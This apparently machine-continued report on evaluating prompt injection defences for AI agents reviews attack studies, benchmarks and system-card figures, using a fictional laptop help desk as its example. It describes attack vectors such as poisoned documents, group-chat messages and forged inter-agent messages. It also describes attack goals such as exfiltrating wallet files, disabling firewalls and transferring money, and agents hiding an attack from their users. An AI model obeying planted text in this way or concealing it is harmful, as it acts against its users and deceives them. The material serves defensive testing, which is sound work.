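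The harmful action in a test should resemble the agent's normal work. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) followed this rule when they designed the public attack competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In one scenario, an agent sorting email marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. For the laptop company, the equivalent is wiping the wrong laptop during a genuine theft case. The test also needs false theft reports with no planted text, to test the checks on requesters.

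After each run, the testers restore the tickets, agent memory and devices to their original state, so one attack doesn't affect the next. A few runs should skip this step to show whether text planted in one run can influence a later ticket.

The testers also run legitimate tickets through the same pipeline. They could use 1,000 tickets from the past year with personal details replaced, including all 78 or so theft reports. They count how many tickets raise an alarm, how many wait for a person and how many the pipeline completes correctly, then repeat the run with the defences off to see how the defences change these counts. With 1,000 tickets, a measured false positive rate of 2.3 percent has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points.

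The results aponly to the configuration tested, so the company has to repeat the test after every change to a model, tool, tool description or agent framework. Such changes come quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a new version of Fable about ten weeks after the previous one. A supplier can also switch models for a single request. In a test for Anthropic, classifiers passed 23 percent of Fable 5.1's runs to the older Opus 4.8. The log should therefore record which model answered.

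### Fourteen attacks on six agents

Few published studies test every part of a multi-agent system. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system with a routing agent and five specialist agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The system analysed financial documents, including companies' filings with the US stock-market regulator, and had no control over accounts or devices.

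Each vector had 50 attack texts. Two security researchers wrote the first ones, and templates varied the names and formatting. The researchers revised texts that failed to get past the agents' standing instructions. An attempt counted as successful if the target agent acted outside its permitted scope.

| Category | Vectors and success rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, through user input | Overriding instructions 22%; imitating the system 18%; redefining the task 16% | 19% |
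| Indirect, through tool results | Poisoned document 48%; response from an outside service 44%; altered output format 38%; tool description 42% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | Poisoned response 36%; overlong message 28%; imitation of a system message 34%; delegation outside the intended route 26% | 31% |
| Cascading, through the routing agent | Misrouted task 32%; corrupted combined result 28%; workflow kept running 24% | 28% |

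Paul and Nandy tested every vector on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest of the three success rates for each vector. The 31.2 percent average across all vectors may therefore overstate how vulnerable any one of these models was, and it is weak evidence about current models. With 50 attempts per vector, the ranking within a category is also uncertain. The 48 percent rate for poisoned documents has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

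They then added four defences. Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of contributors to each message between agents, and the receiving agent quarantines unsigned messages. Sanitisation checks the format and length of everything that enters or leaves an agent, and uses a classifier to look for instructions. Tool restrictions, enforced outside the model, limit each agent to the functions its role requires. Anomaly detection compares the traffic between agents with the expected pattern.

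| Defence | Direct | Tool results | Between agents | Cascading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitisation | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Restricted tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report an overall success rate of 4.2 percent with all four defences, but their table doesn't support that figure. Weighting each category by its number of vectors gives

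(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2 percent

The same method reproduces the paper's 31.2 percent for the undefended system, so the weighting isn't the problem. The joint rates also don't correspond to whole numbers of attacks. With 50 attempts on each of four vectors, 4.6 percent would be 9.2 successes out of 200. The 4.2 percent figure makes the defences look less effective than the table does, so the error doesn't look self-serving, but a reader can't tell which number is right. In a smaller error, the paper calls the routing agent a target in eight vectors, but its list names it in nine.

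### What a signature proves

The 91 percent reduction credited to message signing (from 31 to 2.8 percent) is harder to accept. A signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the agent was free of outside influence. If planted text misleads the routing agent, its software still signs the resulting message, and the device agent accepts it. Peters-Gill and colleagues' attack on agents protected by CaMeL used this kind of genuine message.

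Paul and Nandy explain that planting instructions doesn't let an attacker forge a valid signature, and they credit signing with stopping poisoned responses, imitated system messages and improper delegation. They don't claim that it stops the fourth attack, overlong messages that push the recipient's standing instructions out of its working text. If signing stopped the other three attacks completely and left that one at 28 percent, the category would average 7 percent, not the reported 2.8, so their explanation can't account for the whole reduction.

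One possible explanation is that the test inserted attack messages directly into the channel without a valid key. Signing would stop those messages, but an attacker who can only write a ticket or a document has no access to the channel. Another is that recipients used the record of contributors to reject messages that contained outside text. That would defend against planted text, but in a help desk it would also reject messages about legitimate tickets unless the rules distinguished between permitted uses. The paper doesn't give enough detail to decide between these explanations.

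The laptop company can test signing in its own pipeline by planting text in a ticket, letting the routing agent read the ticket, and having the software sign whatever the routing agent writes. Signing is still useful if other programs can send messages to the device agent, because it stops them from posing as the routing agent.

The sanitisation row has a similar problem. The sanitiser checks messages between agents, and Paul and Nandy gave it a length limit to stop overlong messages. If the limit had worked, the rate for attacks between agents should have fallen to about 24 percent, but it stayed at 31 percent.

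Restricted tools eliminated what the paper calls privilege escalation, but 34 percent of attacks through tool results still succeeded. An agent can still misuse the tools its role includes.

The defences added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second run with 15 messages between agents. The sanitiser's false positive rate was 2.3 percent, so 15 checks could affect up to about 30 percent of honest runs, as calculated earlier. Paul and Nandy don't report how many honest tasks the protected system completed. They tuned the attack texts against the standing instructions, not the new defences, and acknowledge that an attacker who adapts may do better. The study supports using different controls at different points in a pipeline, but its joint success rate isn't a reliable estimate for a help desk.

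### LivePI

Most tests use simulated tools, which may miss failures caused by real accounts and software. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested attacks on OpenClaw, one of the frameworks in Lazer and colleagues' experiments. OpenClaw ran on a working server with email, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attacks were meant to make it send out wallet files, turn off the firewall and security updates, run a downloaded script, forward a summary of the inbox, or transfer money.

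The benchmark contains 169 cases across seven surfaces, or places where an agent can encounter attack text. The researchers restored the fictional user's files before each run, and a language model judged the run afterward. Where the attacker's goal had a concrete effect, the researchers also looked for it in sent mail, transaction records and the server's security settings. They counted an attack as successful only if the planted content influenced the agent and the attacker's goal was achieved. The laptop company could copy most of this procedure.

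| Surface | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat, three services | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Link to a code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
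| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Zhao and colleagues consider the handling of message roles a main cause of the perfect score in group chat. By default, OpenClaw accepted messages from anyone in the group and passed them to the model under the same role as messages from the agent's owner. Email and documents arrived under a separate role for tool results. Choosing a better model did not fix the problem. Because the attacker addressed the agent openly, these cases are closer to direct prompt injection than the benchmark's name suggests.

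A single attack surface can account for most of a model's total. Of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chat, and without them its rate would be 1.9 percent. An attacker who can choose a surface will use the weakest one, so the laptop company should give more weight to its worst entry point than to the average. The four repository cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that code the agent downloads can carry out an attack without persuading the model of anything.

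Zhao and colleagues then tested a defence with GPT-5.3-Codex. Pattern matching screens the text before the model reads it. Rules in ordinary code then allow each proposed tool call, hold it for human review or block it. If several rules apply, the strictest takes precedence. For example, once a session has accessed sensitive data, later calls that could send data out need review.

The attack success rate fell from 27.2 percent to zero. But the researchers had written seven of the rules for the wallet, firewall, email and other resources that the benchmark targets, and they caution against treating the result as general protection. They also counted a call held for review as a stopped attack, which is correct only if the reviewer never approves a harmful call. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers approved most of the harmful calls.

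On ordinary tasks, the rules held eight of 899 tool calls and blocked one, interrupting 1 percent in total. The 899 calls came from 123 tasks, so if each interruption affected a different task, about 7 percent of tasks were interrupted. The per-task figure matters more for an unattended pipeline, because one held call can stop a whole ticket. Zhao and colleagues add that their custom rules did not cover many of the tools in these tasks, so a stricter policy could interrupt more work.

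### What government institutes have tested

Dziemian and colleagues describe the main public injection test with a government role, a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as a sponsor. The paper's co-authors include staff from AISI and from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards agency. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also took part, so the companies behind some of the tested models helped design the test.

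Over several weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. Software checked whether the agent had made the harmful call, and in most scenarios a language model also judged whether the agent's reply to the user concealed the attack. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates depend on the denominator. Participants could try an attack and read the response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions. Participants could also read the preceding conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger, information that an outsider writing to a help desk normally wouldn't have. But participants couldn't continue the conversation after the agent responded.

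The requirement to conceal the attack matters for the laptop company because nobody watches its agents work. An agent could wipe the finance director's laptop and tell the printer's owner only that it had handled the repair request.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the developer Reflection, lists rounds of the competition up to August 2026 and describes a new three-week contest, co-sponsored by Reflection, against agent products in use. Help Net Security reports that AISI also tested the model underlying Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, but gives no prompt injection results. A supplier's statement that AISI tested its model therefore doesn't show how the model handles planted text, let alone how a customer's pipeline does.

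### Reading the figures in system cards

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks and sometimes include prompt injection tests. Anthropic's September 2026 card has results from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from successful competition attacks. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results from July. Gray Swan ran both sets of tests, including those on OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within the stated number of attempts.

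| Test | Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| July | Muse Spark (Meta) | Not given | 16.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Not given | 20.0% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| September | Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | Not given | 9.2% |

Opus 5's rate more than doubled between the two tests, probably because the benchmark changed. The September version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and it counted answers from the fallback model. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash's 9.2 percent therefore can't be compared directly. Anthropic also tested its models without special injection safeguards, while other companies' public services may have had some.

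Besides fixed attacks, Anthropic tested coding agents with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through trial and error. Gray Swan trained it on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against the new ones. The last two columns show results with probes added, which are detectors that check tool results for planted instructions. All the models in the table were allowed to reason before answering.

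| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 had the best result in September's fixed benchmark but the worst of these three against Shade. On the fixed benchmark's coding tasks, attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts only 0.3 percent of the time. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". Shade's attacker trained on the test scenarios, which few outsiders could do. Still, a company choosing a model could reach opposite decisions depending on which table it used.

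The type of interface also makes a large difference. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 percent. The laptop company's agents use tool calls, so results for tool use are more relevant to them. In September's fixed benchmark, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in tool use within 15 attempts. That result would no longer apply if the company let the device agent click through Intune's console instead.

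Testers sometimes get settings wrong. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason, because a default had changed. Newer cards also supersede these figures. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its card, but was more likely to follow some malicious instructions.

### Repeated attempts and clean results

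With the earlier formula for repeated attempts, Paul and Nandy's 4.2 percent success rate becomes

1 − (1 − 0.042)²⁵ ≈ 0.66

or about a 66 percent chance of at least one success in 25 independent attempts. With the 3.2 percent from their table, the chance is still 56 percent.

Real attempts are rarely independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If the attempts were independent, the 4.7 percent rate would rise to 38 percent with ten and 99 percent with 100. Shade's results are similar. At 2.68 percent per attempt, 200 independent attempts should almost always break a scenario, yet no attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 Opus 5 scenarios. Some scenarios are easy to break and others resist every attempt, so testers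 should measure the rate at 10 and 100 attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for one.

A test without any successful attacks needs similar care. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of no success in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance. For 50 trials, that is

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

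or about 6 percent. A quick approximation is three divided by the number of trials. At this upper limit, an attacker with 25 independent attempts would have a 78 percent chance of at least one success, so 50 clean trials are far from proof that the pipeline is safe. Getting the limit below 1 percent takes 299 clean trials, and getting it below 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario is an independent trial, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent. That estimate also assumes that future attacks will resemble those tested, but a determined attacker will try to use different ones.

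The laptop company should calculate the limit separately for each entry point. If 300 clean runs are spread evenly over five entry points, each has only 60 runs and an upper limit of about 5 percent.

### Results to request from a supplier

A buyer or auditor should ask for the following:

1. The harmful events that counted as a success, fixed before the test began.
2. The map of entry points, agents and tools, with any paths the testers left out.
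3. The exact versions and settings of the models, including fallback models, and of the standing instructions, tools and agent framework.
4. Attempted calls, executed calls and effects for each entry point, as counts as well as percentages.
5. Success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, including the rate at the worst entry point.
6. The number of trials behind every zero, with its upper limit at 95 percent confidence.
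7. Who wrote the attacks, whether they knew the defences, and whether they could revise attacks that failed.
8. Results with each defence switched off in turn, to show which ones the pipeline depends on.
9. Results for false requests from insiders, stolen accounts and impostors, without any planted text.
10. The number of attacks that only a human reviewer could have stopped, and how often reviewers approved planted requests.
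11. For honest tickets, the share that raised an alarm, the share the pipeline completed with and without defences, and the added delay.
12. Who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether either sells the defence.
13. The full record of at least one attack, from the original text to the final tool call.
14. The date of the last test and every change to the pipeline since then.
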